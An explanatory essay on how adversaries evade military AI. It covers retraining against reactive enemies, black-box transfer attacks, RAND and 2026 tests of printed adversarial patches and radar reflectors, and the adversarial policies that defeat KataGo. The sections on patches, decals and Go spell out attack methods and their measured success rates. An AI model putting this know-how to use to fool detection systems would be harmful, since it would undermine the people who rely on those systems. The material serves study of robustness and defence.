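In strategic classification, each individual knows the model's rule and chooses a best response to it. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, surveys this field, whose standard examples are loans and university admissions. The decision-maker commits to a rule, and each applicant then changes the features they report from $x$ to the $\hat{x}$ that maximises

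$$\text{value}(\hat{x}) - \text{cost}(x,\hat{x}).$$

This is a special case of performative prediction because the applicants' best responses define a distribution map. Each example is produced by drawing a person from the original population, working out how that person would respond to the rule, and recording the altered features with the unchanged correct answer.

Suppose the launchers are 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings and ordinary lorries are at most 6 degrees warmer. The model flags every vehicle above a threshold. The enemy gains 33 points for an undetected launcher and loses 10 for each degree of cooling. After each round, the engineers find out which vehicles were launchers and put the threshold halfway between the warmest lorry and the coolest launcher in the newest pictures.

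| Round | Threshold | Cost of evading it | Launchers' temperature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 8 | missed |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 7 | missed |
| 3 | 6.5 | 35 | 10 | found |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 8 | missed |

The launchers keep escaping in two rounds out of three indefinitely. If the engineers had left the threshold at 6.5, evasion would not have been worth the effort and they would have found every launcher. But because evasion had stopped, the newest pictures showed only warm launchers, and retraining raised the threshold back to 8. In this example, keeping the older pictures would solve the problem, since the coolest launcher on record would still be at 7 degrees.

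A decision-maker who anticipates the enemy's response would choose a threshold like 6.5 from the start. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, and Perdomo and colleagues point out that it is the same as a performatively optimal model. Anticipating the response doesn't always help this much. If an undetected launcher were worth 50 points, the enemy would cool it by up to 5 degrees, and a threshold low enough to deter that would also flag lorries.

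Most of this research assumes that people know the rule exactly, which Podimata calls far from the truth. Podimata describes work by Ghalme and colleagues showing that hiding a rule can either lower or raise the decision-maker's error, so secrecy could hurt an army as well as help it. People who know the rule are easier to anticipate. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that standard methods become brittle when people don't respond exactly as the theory assumes. An enemy that guesses wrong about the model may therefore be harder to handle than one that guesses right.

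Podimata also distinguishes gaming from genuine change. An enemy that hides a launcher under a wet net has only gamed the model, because the launcher is still there. If the enemy instead withdraws its launchers because they are too easy to find, a retrained model that reports fewer of them is correct, and the predicting side has gained something even though its old model no longer fits.

### Slower and more cautious retraining

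The swings in the launcher example come from moving the model all the way to the newest average. If the engineers move it only halfway, with $e=-1.2$, the predictions are 5, 4.5 and 4.55, and they stay close to the stable value from then on. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, analyse this kind of caution as a penalty on moving far from the previous model, which is a form of regularisation.

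Caution also helps with small samples. An army never observes the true average, only the vehicles it happens to photograph. Kabra and Patel show that if each retraining uses the same number $N$ of new examples, the model never settles exactly. In the launcher example, its mean squared distance from the stable value tends towards

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1-e^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of individual launchers around the average. With a spread of 3 degrees and 25 launchers per round, the typical error would be 0.6 degrees if the enemy did not react. It rises to 0.7 degrees when $e=-0.5$ and to 1.4 when $e=-0.9$, because a highly reactive enemy responds to the model's random errors as well.

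This error disappears if the penalty grows with every round. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) instead proposes letting retraining run for a while and then averaging the later models. Both remedies rely on the enemy's response staying the same. Under one of Kabra and Patel's schedules, new data would have a weight of only about 2 per cent after 50 rounds. If the enemy then introduced a new kind of net, the next retraining would move only about a fiftieth of the way to the new average.

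Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. In the launcher example, the first three predictions were 0, 10 and −2. Dividing the second change by the first gives $e = -12/10 = -1.2$, and the stable value is $10/2.2$, or 4.55. But suppose that better nets lower the starting temperature from 10 to 4 degrees between the two retrainings. The predictions are then 0, 10 and −8, and the same calculation gives $e = -1.8$ and a stable value of 3.57. If the engineers deploy 3.57 as the prediction, the launchers will average $-0.3$. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the response changes over time, unless there is other information about how it changes.

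His most optimistic result also applies less to war than it might seem. He proves that retraining can recover a weak signal that does not depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. If a click on a video is 90 per cent the platform's ranking and 10 per cent the video's quality, retraining will eventually rank videos by quality. In this example the predictions are self-fulfilling, and one of his two methods, which rescales the model after every round, is proven only for that kind of feedback. The other method penalises large predictions and can also make retraining settle against an evasive enemy, but it recovers only the signal's direction, not its size. With $e=-1.2$ and a penalty of 1, the launcher model settles at 3.1 degrees while the launchers average 6.25. This error would not matter for ranking videos, but it would for a detector with a threshold in degrees,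 unless the engineers knew $e$ and corrected for it.

### Enemies that respond late or unevenly

The basic theory assumes that the whole population has adapted before the next retraining. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) drops this assumption and lets the new data depend on both the model and how the population was already behaving. Some groups may react to the latest model while others are still reacting to an older one, as when one brigade hears about a new drone weeks before its neighbour.

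If the enemy in the launcher example always responds one round late, with $e=-0.5$, the predictions become 10, 10, 5, 5, 7.5, 7.5 and so on. Retraining still settles but takes twice as long. The repeated 10 is a more serious problem, because the engineers would see a model that fits the new data perfectly and might conclude that the enemy was not reacting.

A gradual enemy response can make retraining more stable. If the enemy moves only halfway to its preferred temperature each round, the predictions settle even when $e=-1.2$. They are 10, 4, 4.6 and then very close to 4.55. An enemy slowed by training schedules and equipment shortages therefore stabilises retraining in the same way as cautious engineers do.

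But old behaviour can also add to the effect of the model. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the next outcome is $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the previous outcome. Retraining sets $\theta$ equal to $d$, so each step is $2\varepsilon$ times the one before. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the original condition holds, yet the steps grow by 20 per cent each round. Brown and colleagues therefore need the stricter condition $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma) < 1$ for their general theorem.

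They also consider waiting until every group has caught up before retraining. In their simulation with three groups, waiting took fewer retrainings, but ordinary retraining always settled in less time. Waiting suits an army short of computing power, as the Pentagon says it is, but while it waited, the army would be using a model that more and more of the enemy had learned to evade.

### Stable but poor

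Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be of little use. With $e=-0.5$, the launcher model ends up predicting the average launcher temperature exactly, at 6.67 degrees. But if the warmest lorries are at 6 degrees, the gap between lorries and launchers has shrunk from 4 degrees to 0.67, so the enemy has removed most of what made launchers recognisable.

The stable model can also be worse than another model that engineers could have deployed. Kabra and Patel show that the stable model is the best one in simple cases where only the average shifts, as with the launchers, but not if the spread shifts too. Suppose the enemy also varies its launchers more as the prediction rises, adding half a degree of spread for each degree predicted. With $e=-0.5$, the stable model's loss is 11 per cent above the lowest possible.

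*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably leads to the worst possible model. In one version, the data $z$ respond to the model's parameter $\theta$ so that $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. For fixed data the best choice is $\theta = z$, so each retraining shrinks $\theta$ by a quarter, and it converges to zero. But once the data's response is included, the loss is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. The case is artificial, but it satisfies every condition of the convergence theorem.

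An army could easily miss such a problem. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a simple check for stability, which is to collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, and see whether it does better than the current one. Even a bad model passes this check if it is stable. They compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

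Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map, then choosing the model that will do best once people have reacted to it. A bank can do this by trying slightly different rules and watching how applicants respond. An army would have to deploy a model that might miss launchers in every trial, and its estimate would be out of date as soon as the enemy changed its methods.

### Where the theory fits war badly

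All the convergence results need limits on how the data respond to the model. The original theorem, by Perdomo and colleagues, also requires that deploying the same model at two different times lead to the same data. An enemy that has learned something in between will violate this. Brown and colleagues allow for memory but still assume a fixed rule of response, and they admit that nobody can clearly verify in practice that such a rule exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. The theory also assumes bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks, the usual technology for recognising images, generally don't have. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Mofakhami and colleagues have adapted the theory to neural networks by looking at changes in predictions rather than in the model's numbers.

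A new tactic is a harder problem than a strong response. In the launcher example, the enemy can only change how warm its launchers are, which the model measures. If the enemy instead hides its launchers in shipping containers, the picture may contain no launcher to measure. Retraining can account for the containers only after someone discovers what is in them.

The enemy may also delay its response. Suppose launchers stay at 10 degrees through 20 weekly retrainings, then the enemy cools them all to zero on the morning of an offensive. Until then, the model fits perfectly and the estimated sensitivity is zero. Hardt's shortcut gives no warning either, since it works only if the model changes between retrainings. Because the theory averages losses over the data, that morning would count as one bad week in 21, but the army might lose the campaign because of it.

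The other side usually has its own models. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies when retraining settles if several parties retrain at the same time and change one another's data. In the simplest two-sided version of the launcher example, each side's average is 10 plus its own $e$ times the other side's latest prediction, and whether the models settle depends on the product of the two $e$ values. A side with a mild $e$ of $-0.8$ would never reach a stable model against an opponent with $-1.5$, because the product is 1.2, which is above 1.

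Finally, loan applicants want the loan and don't care whether the bank's other predictions are accurate, whereas an enemy may want the model to fail as badly as possible. Brown and colleagues say they assume a weaker adversary than the malicious one in standard theories of online learning, who may pick whatever data cause the greatest loss. Against a malicious adversary, an army has no reason to expect retraining to settle. But choosing the most damaging data requires knowing where the model fails, and a real enemy normally can't look inside it.

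## How can an adversary find a blind spot without seeing the model?

An army that can't look inside an enemy's model can still evade it. The army may learn enough indirectly to design an input that the model will probably get wrong. Or it may simply change something about itself, such as how its soldiers move or what covers its vehicles, and hope that the training data contained nothing similar.

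### Optimised inputs and crude changes

An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a model. Its maker reverses the aim of training, leaving the model's numbers $\theta$ alone and looking for the change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that raises the loss $L$ most:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. An attacker who can edit the image file can alter every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. An attacker who can only reach the vehicle must use paint or printed paper, and can't control the camera's distance.

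The formula contains $f_\theta$, so an adversary needs the model to solve it exactly. Cruder changes can be made without knowing anything about any model. In ArmyInform's *Among the Dead It’s Hard to Spot One Pretending* (2026), a Ukrainian battalion's chief of staff says that Russian infantry near Pokrovsk hide from drones by lying among corpses and pretending to be dead. This might take a soldier outside a model's training data, but it could fool a human drone pilot just as well. The account mentions no effect on AI.

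A crude change, such as lying still, is also risky because the soldier doesn't know whether the enemy's training pictures included people doing that. An optimised pattern is less risky if the attacker has the model the enemy uses, but it may have no effect on a different one.

### What inside knowledge is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the model. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small model to sort pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, which it did correctly 73 per cent of the time. They then attacked the model using five levels of knowledge about it.

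| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's numbers | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute and optimise pictures to fool it. If the original model makes the same mistakes on those pictures, the attack has transferred. Transfer is plausible because models trained on similar data can learn similar cues. If two developers train their models on photos of launchers on pale gravel, a trick that exploits the gravel has a good chance of working on both.

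In this experiment, the attacker's lack of knowledge made little difference. Even the least informed attacker reduced the model's accuracy to slightly above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who could change every pixel in the file, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may also have been so alike that any substitute would resemble the original. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the model's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. They caution that results will vary from case to case.

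An attacker may not have to guess the model's design. Feldman, Dant and Massey (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, 2019) pointed out that developers often adapt a large public model to a new task instead of training one from scratch. Only a few such models existed, and anyone could download and study them. They argued that weaknesses in the public version would probably survive in the military one, because adaptation changes only a small part of the network, but they did no experiment to test this. An army can avoid the problem by training its own model on secret data, which they expected to be safer but more expensive.

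### Captured equipment

A drone that chooses its targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board, so whoever captures the drone may also get the model. Ukrainian forces intercepted one such drone, the Russian V2U, near Pokrovsk, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, which does not mention anyone recovering a model from it. A system like Maven is less exposed because its models run on servers, and a captured tablet would not necessarily contain them.

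Zhang and colleagues tested one precaution against model theft, in which the owner divides the training data, trains a separate model on each part and keeps the spares in reserve in case an enemy obtains the one in use. Splitting the data left the models more vulnerable to an attacker who knew nothing about them. Three models trained on a third of the data each were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under such an attack, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all of it. Zhang and colleagues would consider the precaution only where theft is very likely.

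### Watching how the other side reacts

Shaza Arif (2025), writing in The Forge, describes extraction attacks, in which an attacker sends a model many queries to obtain sensitive information. An attacker can do this to a commercial model that anyone can use over the internet. A military model does not answer the enemy's queries, but the enemy can observe how the army using it reacts to what its forces see and hear.

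In a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, a Ukrainian veteran describes a fake radio call at Kotlyne, near Pokrovsk, that shows how much a reaction can reveal. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was in a command post whose men were due to occupy a trench the next day. Nobody there knew whether Ukrainians or Russians held it, but they knew the Russians listened to their radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers come out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and start searching the trench.

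The call gave the Ukrainians the answer about the trench and also showed that the Russians were listening live and reacted within minutes. The Ukrainians later used the same method to pretend they still held ground while evacuating survivors elsewhere.

All the reactions at Kotlyne came from people. The author also proposes using deception against software that classifies signals and images, but he says he has not observed its effect on such software. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what these classifiers decide. His company, Fog Defence, develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

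Reactions reveal less about a model than about a patrol, because people and weapons stand between the model's output and anything the enemy can see. Suppose a model recognises a dummy gun 80 per cent of the time, and officers order a strike on one in four of the guns it reports. The enemy puts out a dummy and no strike comes. The chance that the model recognised it is still

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.75}{0.8\times 0.75 + 0.2} = 0.75.$$

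The enemy has learned almost nothing from the lack of a strike, since the officers may have had better targets or too few shells. A strike would be more informative, but it wouldn't show whether the model or an analyst had spotted the gun.

### Trial and error

An army can also find a blind spot without studying the model or its owner. Units try different tactics, those that suffer fewer losses keep using theirs, and others copy them. The raider who changed roads only after a failed raid was adapting this way.

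Russian infantry tactics may be an example. Forces News' *Masquerade warfare and barefoot infantry* describes soldiers fighting in small groups on motorcycles rather than in mechanised assaults, and using fog and darkness to hide from drones. Some have reportedly worn civilian clothes to infiltrate Ukrainian positions. Forces News attributes these changes to drones in general and does not show that any of the new tactics degraded a prediction model.

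Trial and error is also slow when losses are rare. Suppose an ordinary supply run has a 10 per cent chance of being hit, and a new method halves that chance. If a battalion tries each method 20 times, the new one will look no better than the old one almost four times in ten. An army that pools reports from thousands of runs will notice the difference. It can then adopt the new method without knowing whether the method defeated a model, a drone pilot or the gunners.

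### RAND's tests under field conditions

Zhang and colleagues studied whether an enemy could use adversarial examples in a war. In their scenario, the United States looks for a valuable enemy asset using aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software combines the detections, and people review them. To stay hidden, the enemy tries to cause missed detections. The study did not cover decoys, which cause false detections.

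They assumed that the enemy could not tamper with data inside American networks, since an enemy with that access could do more damage in other ways. The enemy would therefore have to change a physical object or a transmitted signal. Several of the experiments nevertheless gave the attacker complete knowledge of a model or let the attacker edit the data directly. Because the attacker had these advantages, the failed attacks are better evidence of what is feasible than the successful ones.

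The researchers optimised colourful patches against three models, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. For the camera test, they put printed patches on a Jeep and drove it around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). The patches interfered with detection only at low altitude, where a model might detect two objects instead of one. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

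A companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". This is a stronger claim than the main study makes, perhaps because a Jeep that a model detects as two objects is still not hidden. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they judged some results by eye and did not explore conditions systematically. The models were also mediocre. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. Hartnett and colleagues considered this realistic, because armies will often use lightly adapted models in places that differ from the training data.

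Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft film. They also argued that a patch on a moving vehicle would fail even if it worked in 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Their argument assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is doubtful because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

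The radar test used a crude change instead of an optimised pattern. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, on the vehicles in radar images. The model's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it locates and identifies vehicles, fell from 57 to 32. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56, but the engineers could do this only because they knew about the reflectors. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks meant to hide something are hard to notice.

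In the audio test, software had to identify speakers of Mandarin Chinese. It was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings and 70 per cent after an optimised attack. Adding static lowered accuracy to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. This was not a fair test of the optimised attack, which was designed to fool software that transcribes speech. But the attack also stopped working when Zhang and colleagues transmitted it by radio, because ordinary noise spoiled it. They warned that newer audio attacks were approaching practical use, with reported success rates of 34 to 68 per cent against unfamiliar models.

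The researchers concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because they demand a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. This is reassuring about optimised patterns but not about enemies in general, since some of those cheaper methods damaged the models most.

### Newer tests with printed patches

Two studies from 2026 add measurements that RAND's Jeep test lacked. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used full knowledge of the model to attack YOLOv3, an older detector they had adapted to overhead pictures of cars. In digital tests, its mean average precision was 56 without a patch, 20 with a random pattern on the car's roof, and 6 with an optimised patch of the same size. Covering the roof with any pattern therefore accounted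 for about 70 per cent of the fall from 56 to 6. Optimisation mattered more for the detector's confidence that an object was present, which fell by 29 per cent with the random pattern and 73 per cent with the optimised patch.

The physical test involved three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. Woo and Lee do not give detection rates for it. They compare the detector's average confidence with and without the printed patch:

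| Patch | From about 40 m | From about 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20–34% of normal | 21–75% of normal |
| Around the car | 43–75% of normal | not given |

Lower confidence does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the car, and the results include no random pattern for comparison. The table of physical results also credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. The most useful finding is that patterns around the car reduced the detector's confidence most in the digital test, but the roof patch did better on real cars. Woo and Lee think this is because small shifts in position make a pattern on the ground less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car.

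Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, examined distance and angle more systematically, but mostly in simulation. They designed a decal that a particular printer could reproduce and that would fit on one flat vehicle panel. They optimised it against two models and also tested it on others. One of the two known models was a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. The table shows how often the decal made this model fail on vehicles it had previously recognised, with the camera almost directly overhead.

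| Height of the camera | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

The success rate also depended on the camera's angle. Averaged over all heights, it was 29 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, 7 per cent at 30 to 40 degrees, and zero beyond 60. Lighting had less effect. Both trends agree with what RAND saw in the desert. An enemy usually can't choose where the drone flies.

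The decal hardly affected the four models that draw boxes around objects, including the one it was designed for. It succeeded 3 to 7 per cent of the time, and an ordinary decal of the same size succeeded at least half as often.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, scaling the distances to match the simulation. At the simulated heights, the decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of pictures. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen one time in 20, so they treat 13.3 per cent as the upper limit. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, which is below that limit, so the test was too small to show whether the decal does worse in reality than in simulation. They also state that the test is not evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

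### From a known model to an unknown one

An attack can lose much of its effectiveness even in laboratory tests. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, and every one succeeded against the known segmentation model. A single decal designed to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. The second result is the relevant one for an army that paints a vehicle, because it can't repaint for every photograph.

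The effect on a different model is much harder to predict. Over the full set of test pictures, the single decal succeeded about 15 per cent of the time against the known segmentation model. It succeeded 2 per cent of the time against a larger model from the same family, and 78 per cent of the time against an unrelated model that the attackers had never used. Shrestha and colleagues flag the last result as unusual, because that model had already recognised an abnormal share of the vehicles without the decal. Still, an attacker who saw only the 15 per cent rate could not have predicted the other two, so transfer gives an enemy some chance against an unknown model but no way of knowing how large that chance is.

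In a laboratory, an attacker can check whether an attack works by running the model again. Researchers who looked for weaknesses in superhuman Go programs could play them as often as they liked. In the field, the enemy doesn't see the model's score and may not know which model it faces or whether radar is also in use. A printed pattern that makes a model misread a camera image has no effect on a radar image.

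A crude change loses less of its effect in the field, because it doesn't rely on a particular model. A vehicle in a closed shed is hidden from a camera, whatever software processes the video. But for changes that leave something visible, such as a soldier lying still, the published evidence mostly covers what soldiers do, not how models respond. None of the experiments described here used a model in military service. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon measure attack rates on the models it uses.

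## What do defeats of superhuman game programs show?

The players who fought against RAID had no chance to study the software and work out how to beat it. Computer scientists have run the harder test, in which the opponent can study the system, on programs that play the board game Go. The best of these programs are far stronger than any human, anyone can download several of them, and every game has a clear winner. This makes Go a clean test of whether a very strong system can have a weakness that an opponent can exploit.

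Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. Given a position, KataGo's neural network predicts which moves are promising and how likely the player is to win. It learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. During a game, KataGo also searches through possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits.

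A program that trains by playing against a copy of itself can learn to fix the weaknesses that the copy exploits. In idealised versions of this self-play, the program provably reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, like the guard's dice in the example of the two roads. Real self-play has no such guarantee, because if neither copy ever tries a certain plan, neither learns to answer it.

### How the researchers trained an attacker

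Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo using only legal moves. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its predictions, but it couldn't read the network's internal numbers. KataGo was frozen, so it did not learn from its defeats.

The attacker started with a random network, so it would have lost every game against the full KataGo and learned little. It therefore played first against an early, weak version, which was available because KataGo's developer publishes the whole training history. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that used more and more search. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

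The first attacker exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and under the scoring rules for computers KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's.

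Human players would have removed the doomed stones and given KataGo the win, so some people suspected that KataGo was just following human customs. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its features for human-style play and that it had trained under the computer rules. Still, this attack stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A new attacker trained against that version found a much more serious weakness.

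### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

The new attacker first places a small group of stones. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points beside it. An amateur would see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

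| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move, so it did not win by searching more deeply. More search does help KataGo. The researchers picked ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers trained against versions of KataGo that search more learn to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

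The attacker is otherwise a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank on a public Go server. Its victories over KataGo, which beats every human, therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

Finding that weakness took about a million games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this used 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 10 per cent, based on a higher estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo.

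### Other programs and a human player

The researchers also tested the attacker against two superhuman programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

A human transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. With the same method, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

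Pelrine did better than the attacking program against unfamiliar opponents because he understood the idea and could adapt it, while the program kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it played Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack against a public system and then use it on a closed one.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

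Tseng and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would work. They trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these hand-built positions, a version that went through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different kind of neural network. The last column compares the amount of training for each attacker, including that of any earlier attacker it was built on, with the amount for the program it attacked.

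| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, from the same series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | cyclic, from the same series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
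| | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

A year of training KataGo on hand-built positions did not stop new cyclic attacks, and one attacker found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero, and the cyclic attacker's from 65 per cent to 3 per cent.

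Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the May version. The new attack used a larger, elongated ring. The adaptation took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is the work one graphics processor of a certain type does in a day), less than 1 per cent of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo. That figure excludes the computing used to train the earlier attackers.

In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained until it made progress against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18 per cent of KataGo's training games. The final version beat all the earlier attackers most of the time but became somewhat weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits, it still lost most games to the last attacker in the series, which it had not trained against.

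Two attackers trained separately from the series also found new versions of the ring. When KataGo used 512 visits, one won 81 per cent of games and the other 91 per cent. At 4,096 visits they won only 4 and 5 per cent, so the defence had achieved something. Learning to resist a known attack also took relatively little compute. KataGo's side of the nine rounds used 282 GPU-days, while the attackers used 5,114. But the defenders had to supply the compute for finding the attacks too, and each new version of the ring required more training. A human sees all the versions as the same trick, and anyone who knows how to stop one can stop the others.

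KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch. The new program won two of three games against professionals. It was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, and it became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got better at normal Go.

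The 467 per cent in the table makes this attack look harder than it was, because the new program was trained only briefly and the figure includes all the compute used to train the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program itself. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play, which all these programs share, causes the weakness, but they have not tested this.

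### Work since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network lowered what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 per cent. They trained their networks for the full-size board on human games instead of self-play. The result is encouraging, but it measures resistance to a known attack, which Tseng and colleagues had found easier to achieve than resistance to new ones.

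Other researchers are trying to make weaknesses easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an attacker before searching for situations in which a program fails. If it worked for Go, defenders could train against many more attacks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a new form of adversarial training, in which programs train against attackers, made the programs more robust in small games.

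It is uncertain whether today's KataGo could withstand a new attacker. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing that month.

### What carries over to war

The Go experiments show that a system can be excellent on average and still have a blind spot that an opponent can exploit almost every time. The camouflage-net model had too few training examples, but KataGo trained on tens of millions of games, had the entire board as input and was better than any human. It still had a weakness, so an army can't rule one out in its own model just because the model scored well in tests.

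Long use of a program doesn't rule out exploitable weaknesses. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. KataGo also reported 99 per cent certainty of winning through most of the games it lost, so its confidence would not have warned an officer relying on it.

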